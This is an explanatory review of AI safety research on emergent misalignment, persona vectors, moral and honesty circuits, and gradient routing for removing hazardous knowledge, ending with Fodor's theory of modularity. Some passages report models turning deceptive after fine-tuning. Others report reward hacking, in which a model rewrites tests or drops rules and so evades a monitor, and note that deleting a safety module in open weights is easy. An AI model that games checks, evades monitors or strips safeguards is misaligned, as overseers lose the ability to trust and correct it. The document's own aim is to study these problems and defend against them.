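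Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They also produced it in o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers was enough, even without examples of a malicious character for the model to copy.

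A larger replication shows how much the effect varies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

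If a model deceives 20% of the time before the training and 60% afterwards, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table shows the averages over the datasets for six of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
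| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training barely affected Qwen3.8-27B, but that may only be because the model's unusual design let the fine-tuning method change the attention sublayers in just 16 of its 64 layers. The Gemma results are more informative, because the models became much more deceptive but hardly any more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). These behaviours often change separately, whereas one would expect them to change together if one setting controlled all of a model's values. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

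How misalignment spreads also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between each test question and the bad training examples in the original model's activations. Questions closer to those examples tended to get worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also predicted some of the variation between questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

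Some findings may come from accidents in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o. Whether response length contributed to that result is unknown.

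### Directions that change a model's character

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set, in this case 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

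The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on various kinds of bad advice or code. Both effects extended across subjects. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. But different features produced different misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

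Anthropic's work on *persona vectors*, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, started from named traits. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain, the researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared the activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

"Persona Vectors" extracted vectors for personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The vectors could be used to predict how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering with them could produce or suppress those changes. The traits tended to shift together during fine-tuning, so they aren't independent.

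In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues computed a direction for this resemblance by subtracting the average activation over the roles from the assistant's average activation.

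They then used the direction to keep models in character. Their method, *activation capping*, changes an activation h only when it falls too far from the assistant's end of the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at position 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it up to 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a malicious character, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

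It is more doubtful that all misaligned models share one direction. A separate 2025 study by Soligo and other colleagues compared models trained on different bad datasets. According to Li and colleagues, the misalignment directions in that study had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats, but in Olmo-3.1-32B the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%, so an auditor who deletes a "misalignment direction" found in one model could make another model worse.

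The evidence for shared components is better, at least among similar datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs.

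| Bad advice used in training | Misaligned answers | Five random heads replaced | Top five heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 34% | 23% |
| Finance | 51% | 55% | 13% |
| Extreme sports | 42% | 43% | 11% |

Five heads therefore account for much of the effect in finance and sports, but rather less of it in medicine. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and some misalignment remained in every copy.

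### Does a direction contain values or select them?

Beckmann and Butlin think persona vectors select among dispositions whose content is already spread through the network, so they call the vectors *gateway features*. On this reading of the results, a few directions can control a model's character without containing its values. Another reading is that the values are compact, because so few directions control the model's character.

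A direction in a model's activations might contain a value, or it might only select a disposition stored elsewhere. Steering along it should change behaviour on many tasks in either case, so steering alone can't distinguish the two. Ablation should give different results. If the direction contains the value, removing it should remove the value and make the old behaviour hard to restore. If it only selects the disposition, removing it should change the model's default behaviour, but another prompt or a little more training should bring the old behaviour back.

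They also differ on transfer to new situations. A compact value should have much the same effect wherever it applies. A selector's effect will depend on what the rest of the network has learned to do in each situation, so it may vary considerably.

Nadaf ran the most direct tests, all in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In these tests, the model read identical text after one of two prompts, which described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Since the text was the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped in a small persona subspace, which existed before any bad training.

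Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were misaligned, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left the figure at 27.5%. This is weaker evidence for compact values than it appears, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. The intervention may have stopped it from learning to give bad advice on any subject.

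Timing made a large difference, as removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited a model's weights to clear the subspace, then added the persona direction back to the activations. The edited model became misaligned again at the same dose as an unedited one. This is consistent with the disposition surviving the edit, though Nadaf concedes that the edits may have targeted the wrong directions in the weights.

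Nadaf's other experiment supports the gateway reading more clearly. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no bad training, caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers, and the answers remained coherent. A handful of directions could hardly contain reckless medical advice, political opinions and ideas for making quick money, so the model must already have been able to produce these, and the added directions triggered them. Beckmann and Butlin make the same argument about fine-tuning, since examples of insecure code can't teach a model who an evil character would invite to dinner.

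Results from other models fit this too. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the assistant does not determine a character's values. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction for how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, the same direction still represented the model's preferences, but those preferences had changed, and it was strongly active for phishing.

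Misalignment can also persist after training that appears to remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and training with a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. After each remedy, a model could pass the standard tests but still be broadly misaligned when certain cues appeared in the conversation. If the training had removed a compact value, such cues should not have restored it so easily.

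Other experiments tested whether changing one trait also changes others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised its honesty score to 79.4%, but only partly restored its other values, as 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. The vector still worked after fine-tuning had changed the model's character, which supports the idea of a fairly stable control for honesty.

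Several different vectors can also change the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. These reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, even though they pointed in quite different directions from it. Protecting only the purpose-made vector would therefore leave other ways to change the trait.

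On balance, the evidence fits the gateway reading better. A small set of directions can strongly influence which character a model adopts, and this influence is about as concentrated as the refusal direction's control over refusing. But what that character does in a given situation depends on much more of the network. Most of this evidence comes from models playing crude villains. None of these experiments looked for a direction that makes an agent stay within its authority, and finding a direction for being evil doesn't imply that one exists.

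### Looking for moral judgement and honesty

A more direct approach is to look for the part of a model that makes moral judgements. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

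For each model, Liga and colleagues found the ten attention heads that had the largest effect on its answers to moral prompts. They then divided these heads' share of the total effect for moral pairs by their share for other kinds of judgement. If the heads were specialised in morality, this ratio should be well above 1. It was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

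On a separate set of ethical scenarios, removing the heads reduced the difference between the models' judgements of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. But it weakened judgements about manners or prudence just as much as moral ones. So moral judgement in these models is partly localised but can hardly be separated from other kinds of evaluation. An auditor could find and test these heads, but could not treat them as a moral module in the functional sense.

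Liga and colleagues did find some information specific to morality. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models favoured the same standard as the human raters 81–92% of the time. Removing the direction for moral words, or swapping it for another standard's, weakened moral judgements by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened other judgements less or not at all. The models can evidently distinguish moral questions from questions about manners, but they use little of that information when they judge.

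This makes other claims to have found moral components harder to accept without the same controls. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) selects, for each value in a standard psychological list, the few neurons whose output is most aligned with a direction for that value. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) finds that neurons labelled as ethical are unusually common among those most active on moral prompts, but has not yet tested whether they affect the answers. In both cases, the neurons might be involved in evaluation in general, or respond to moral vocabulary. Liga and colleagues found that most of their supposedly moral features detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt.

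Probes for honesty can also rely on surface features. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes to recognise models that had learned to give false answers. The probes were almost perfect on the original questions but scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases (guessing gives 0.5). The signal was spread over many directions in Gemma-2 models but nearly confined to one in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

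In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general and specialised directions for truth. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked on most others but failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well, so a general direction exists, but the specialised directions worked better for steering. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot had moved the model's representation of sycophantic lies even further from the other kinds, so an honesty probe needs testing on those lies before anyone uses it to audit a chatbot.

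## Can training confine a chosen function to one part of a network?

*Gradient routing*, unlike penalties on connections, lets developers control what a part of a network learns. They set aside part of the network before training and arrange for one kind of training material to change only that part. In the terms of the first section, they try to turn an architectural module into a functional one. Most of the experiments concern hazardous knowledge, though a few from 2024 onwards try this with behaviour.

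### How gradient routing works

When a network trains on an example, it makes a prediction, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. That rate of change is the weight's *gradient*. Ordinary training moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each step by a mask m:

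θ ← θ − η · m · (gradient of θ)

Here θ is a weight and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The mask m depends on both the weight and the example. If η is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.5, an ordinary step (m = 1) lowers the weight by 0.05. If m is 0, that example doesn't change the weight.

Suppose a developer wants to be able to remove virology from a model. The developer first labels the virology texts in the training data and sets aside some neurons for them. The masks let those texts update only the chosen neurons, but every part of the network can still contribute to predictions on the texts. Training otherwise runs as usual, and at the end the developer deletes the chosen neurons.

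Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and first tried it on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the picture. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct pictures from the second 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training wouldn't have separated the digits like this, since a network trained on only one of the two sets can reconstruct the other quite well.

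### Absorption, and the comparison with filtering

A developer who can label the virology texts could simply leave them out of training. Researchers judge other methods against this approach, called *data filtering*, because a model can hardly produce information it never learned.

Filtering depends on accurate labels, though. Harmless documents can contain dangerous passages, and classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the hazardous texts, but 56% of what it flags is harmless. A less cautious classifier would discard less of the useful text but miss more of the dangerous text, and the whole network would learn from what it missed.

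Gradient routing seems to work for some of these missed texts too, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Training on the labelled texts creates useful features in the chosen part, which then help the network predict similar unlabelled texts. Because those predictions are already fairly good, training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same material.

Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

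They also tried to remove a small model's ability to predict children's stories about forests and trees. When every forest story was labelled, filtering held up best after they retrained the models on a few of those stories. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering, before and after retraining. But the routed model was also worse at predicting other stories, and it got worse as they routed more data.

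Absorption seems to work only if the chosen part is active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design in which only one expert per layer processes each text. The general expert processed the unlabelled forest stories and learned them. Deleting the forest expert therefore achieved nothing unless every story had a label.

The results were less clear-cut in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a small group of neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of texts related to bioweapons. A little further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The error on the bioweapons texts stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web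 text, even after the model had retrained on two of the bioweapons texts. Leaving the 20 words out of the error calculation made little difference, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues blocked the error signal at chosen activations. This disturbs the learning of earlier layers and still lets some of the hazardous material reach weights outside the chosen part. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally, then set the unwanted ones to zero. Their method, which they call *selective gradient masking*, treats three kinds of text differently.

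| Training text | While the model predicts | While the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All parts are active | Only the chosen part changes |
| Unlabelled | All parts are active | All parts change |
| Labelled as harmless | The chosen part is off | Only the rest changes |

The last row prepares the rest of the network to work alone, as it must after the deletion.

To measure how much escapes, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

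leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same texts would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of them as normal. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though that range is very small.

Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence of absorption in the same model. With the masks off, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the Spanish part than English text did, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network. If the rest of the network learns little Spanish, the direction of the updates must matter as well as their size. They leave the question of direction for later work.

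They then tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's topic labels. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model ended up worse at biology than either filtered model, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. With masking, the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

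To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the researchers retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never had anything removed. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, a popular *unlearning* method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 13 million. However, Spanish and Wikipedia biology are only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop a user from pasting it into the conversation.

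### Sixteen configurations from one training run

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer might want a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for everybody else, and training a large model twice is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore designed *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM, which give each sensitive subject its own removable neurons in every layer. With four subjects, the output of a feed-forward sublayer is

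h = C(x) + s₁M₁(x) + s₂M₂(x) + s₃M₃(x) + s₄M₄(x)

C is the general-purpose core, each M is the module for one subject, and each s is a switch that the developer sets to 1 or 0. Four switches can be set in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so one training run gives 16 configurations. GRAM has no learned router. Labels determine which module is active during training, and the developer sets the switches afterwards.

Virology text always updates the virology module, but it updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Updating the general weights more often improves the model's virology knowledge when the module is on, but more of that knowledge remains when the module is off. On general text, the training occasionally switches on a random module so that the general weights learn to work with or without one.

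The researchers report performance as a *compute ratio*, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it reached the same prediction error as the model being tested. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for whatever the model should keep and a ratio as low as possible for the rest.

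On children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again performed almost as well as filtering. Training five filtered models took five times as much computation as one ordinary run, while GRAM took the same amount as one run and made the active feed-forward sublayers at most 10% larger.

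Training a model on general text and then adding a small LoRA adapter for each subject is simpler and worked about as well. But the adapters interfered with one another, while GRAM's virology performance held steady when all four modules were on. GRAM also removed the unwanted subjects better when half the training data had no labels, scoring 0.60 on those subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute that result to absorption but have not tested this explanation directly.

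Roland and colleagues also repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest. Here the models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The compute ratio for the lost subjects fell as the models grew, with both GRAM and filtering. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Someone worried about misuse will care about absolute ability, and the researchers point out that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

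The robustness test simulated a fairly weak attacker, who retrains the model on about half a million tokens. GRAM and filtering resisted this well, while an unlearning method applied after training mostly failed. All the scores measure prediction error, so they don't show directly whether a model could help with a real task. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

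### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. *Safin-1.5*, mentioned earlier, puts hazardous material into removable experts, and Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe a way to do this with an MoE model that already exists. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer. Each one begins as a copy of an existing expert that hazardous text uses unusually often:

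Δ = (share of hazardous tokens using the expert) − (share of general tokens using it)

An expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones scores only 0.02, because it handles both kinds at nearly the same rate. One that handles 12% and 1% scores 0.11 and is a better candidate for copying. Jin and colleagues weaken the originals of the copied experts and then continue training. During this training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and two extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Finally, they delete the new experts and clean up the remaining model with a small amount of RMU.

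The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing scores 25%. "Further training" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction examples, without the life-science ones.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| Cleanup only | 42% | 33% | 49% |
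| Both | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Cleanup only, then further training | 79% | 81% | 72% |
| Both, then further training | 63% | 65% | 56% |
| Further training before the final deletion | 43% | 55% | 41% |

Deleting the new experts alone left most of the hazardous knowledge in place, and cleanup alone removed more of it. The new experts did matter, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score. The new experts held a copy of much of the knowledge, but the rest of the model held a good deal of it too.

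The new experts helped most with durability. After further training, models that had received only the cleanup recovered nearly everything, while models that had also had the experts deleted recovered less. To get the best results, shown in the last row, the developer has to put the hazardous experts back during the further training, so that the experts can absorb related material, and then delete them just before release. Someone who downloads a public model cannot do this, because the experts are already gone. The row above, where the results are considerably weaker, is therefore a better guide to what happens when users fine-tune a released model.

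The exam scores also show entanglement. After the full treatment, Intern-S2 got 68% on the biology and health subjects of a general exam, compared with 86% after cleanup alone, while its scores on other subjects were nearly the same. REX removed more of the dangerous specialist knowledge, but it also removed a fair amount of ordinary medical knowledge.

### Letting documents group the experts

All these methods need labels for the subjects that matter. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gets experts to specialise by subject without labels. It relies on the assumption that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. The router averages its probabilities over the whole document and picks a pool of the experts with the highest averages. Every token in that document must then use experts from the pool. For instance, a medical article might get a pool of 32 experts out of 128,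 and each of its tokens would use eight of them.

The size of the pool varies at random during training so that the model doesn't come to depend on one size. Wang, Bhagia and Min also had to balance the experts' workloads over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would spread each document's tokens across all the experts again. Qiu and colleagues had found that such narrow balancing prevents specialisation.

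They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, a billion of them active for each token, on a trillion tokens. With all its experts in use, it performed about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, though slightly worse on four of five groups of tests. They then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject.

| Experts kept | Drop in EMO | Drop in an ordinary MoE model |
|---|---|---|
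| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Both models had scored only about 43% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point drop leaves a score barely above guessing. A single worked example was enough to identify a suitable set of experts. When tokens were grouped by their routing, the groups in EMO matched themes such as health or US politics, while those in the ordinary model matched categories such as prepositions and proper names.

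The experiment shows that the medical experts are nearly sufficient for medical questions. It doesn't show that the model would fail at medicine without them, because other experts might contain enough medical knowledge to take over. It therefore leaves open whether hazardous knowledge could be removed by disabling the experts that specialise in it. As future work, Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest disabling groups of experts to control what a model can do, and watching for suspicious mismatches, such as a maths question that activates the experts for creative writing.

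### Can behaviour be confined as well?

A classifier can at least try to label knowledge by subject. Behaviour is harder to label, particularly when a model behaves well only while someone is watching. Cloud and colleagues built a toy version of this problem, in which an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. Only some episodes let the training process detect which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could see in advance which squares were under observation.

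The agent had two experts. Only the diamond expert learned from observed episodes that ended at the diamond, and only the ghost expert learned from those that ended at the ghost. Unobserved episodes updated the network normally. After training, the agent ran with only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as agents trained by ordinary methods with 30% observed. An agent trained simply to avoid observed ghosts learned to do so, but it headed for nearby ghosts when they were unobserved.

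The same difficulty arises in real reinforcement learning. Models often engage in *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by rewriting a test so that any answer passes. Developers can penalise cases that a monitor flags, but the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor's flags to decide which parts of the model to update. They attach two adapters to an already trained model. Flagged attempts update only the "forget" adapter, at double strength, and unflagged attempts update both. The researchers then delete the forget adapter.

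In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the code that tests it. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number be used only once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor could detect only the first trick. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

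With gradient routing, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Deleting an adapter without first routing anything to it left cheating at about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the routing.

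Absorption may have had little to do with this result. The model was already getting full reward from the trick the monitor could see, so finding the others would not have increased its reward. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, undetectable cheating did occur during training, and the deletion still suppressed much of it. A lack of incentive can't explain that suppression. Ward and colleagues nevertheless describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

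They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labelled. They then tested it on 99 tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The routed model never cheated, while a model trained without routing cheated on about 80% of tasks. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, most of the methods did about equally well. These results come from a single training run, and developers don't always want a model to refuse to cheat when asked, since a security team might ask it to.

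These experiments show that a developer can confine at least one kind of bad behaviour, but the method has more ways to fail here than when it is used to confine knowledge. If the model cheats on every attempt, it never produces honest work to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and in several of the tests a simple penalty gave better task performance. The researchers also chose tasks on which they knew penalties would backfire, and their reinforcement-learning experiments used monitors with simple blind spots. A language-model monitor may be fooled in less predictable ways.

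### Removing a hazard and holding a safeguard

In most of these experiments, developers confine a function they want to remove. Once it is gone, it doesn't matter how it worked or whether the router would have chosen it. As with *Safin-1.5*, developers can test the model that people will use, and a good enough test could find anything the removal left behind.

A module that held safety behaviour or values would have to stay in the network. The rest of the network would have to activate it, its output would have to be right, and later layers would have to act on that output. The grid experiment comes closest to this, because the agent kept the expert with the wanted behaviour. It worked because Cloud and colleagues switched the other expert off and forced the agent to use the diamond expert at every step. They acknowledge that the approach requires whatever remains to behave coherently, which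 is easy to achieve on a small grid and much harder in a model that has to write software.

An attacker would also find it much harder to restore deleted knowledge than to disable a safety module. Restoring the biology that Shilov and colleagues removed would take tens of millions of tokens of biology text and the computing power to train on it. Disabling a safety module in a model with public weights would only require setting the module's weights to zero. Gradient routing allows a module to be deleted cleanly, which helps developers remove virology knowledge but would also help an attacker remove safety behaviour.

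Selective gradient masking could make the problem worse, because it trains the rest of the network to work well with the chosen part switched off. If that part were a safety module, the network would remain fully capable without it. Absorption might add to this. The module would also learn from unlabelled examples of considerate behaviour, so the rest of the network would learn less consideration of its own. Nobody has tested this, but both effects follow from how the method works on knowledge.

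Removing knowledge can also be unsafe. A model that knows no virology may fail to notice that a request about viruses is dangerous, or to warn a user who is about to make a mistake in the laboratory. It may also learn the missing material from user-supplied documents. In a discussion of GRAM, one reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues replied that it would, because supplying or rederiving the knowledge takes more computation, and the developer of a closed model can watch conversations for either.

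For behaviour, the more promising use of gradient routing is therefore probably Ward and colleagues' approach of collecting a bad habit in a part of the network that developers can delete. This works only if someone can recognise at least some examples of the habit. It also leaves the model's values wherever they were, since the rest of the network determines the model's behaviour after the deletion.

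## Does the human mind have modules for judgement and morality?

The human brain is the best-studied system that has both knowledge and values, and researchers disagree about whether it consists of modules. The modern debate began with Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor thought people have modules for perceiving the world and understanding language, but none for deciding what to believe or do. Others have since argued that the whole mind is modular, and some have proposed a module for moral judgement.

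### Fodor's nine features

Fodor listed nine features of modules instead of giving a strict definition, and counted a system as a module if it had most of them "to some interesting extent". The table lists the features with examples, mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow subject matter | Recognising voices |
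| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The person can't observe its intermediate steps | Listeners notice what a sentence means, but not how they worked it out |
| Speed | It finishes within about half a second | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere | The Müller-Lyer illusion |
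| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | Vision might deliver "dog", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | An area called MT, for detecting motion |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage causes a specific deficit | Losing the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures in a set order and at a set pace | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

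Encapsulation matters most because it helps explain several of the other features. A system that uses little information can work quickly and will tend to give simple answers. If the person's wishes also don't affect it, the person can't stop it from running.

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) introduces modularity with the blink reflex. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but you will still blink if the friend's finger comes close enough, fast enough. The reflex has no access to what you know about your friend. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the game and the opponent, and on whether the player is trying to win.

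Perception involves inference, as chess does, because the light that reaches the eye doesn't settle what is out there and the brain has to fill in the rest. But like blinking, it ignores much of what the person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and wants the illusion to disappear. Fodor concludes that perception uses some background knowledge, because an inference needs premises, but not everything the person knows. On this view, a module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. This also makes evolutionary sense, because an animal that saw whatever it expected or hoped to see would not survive long.

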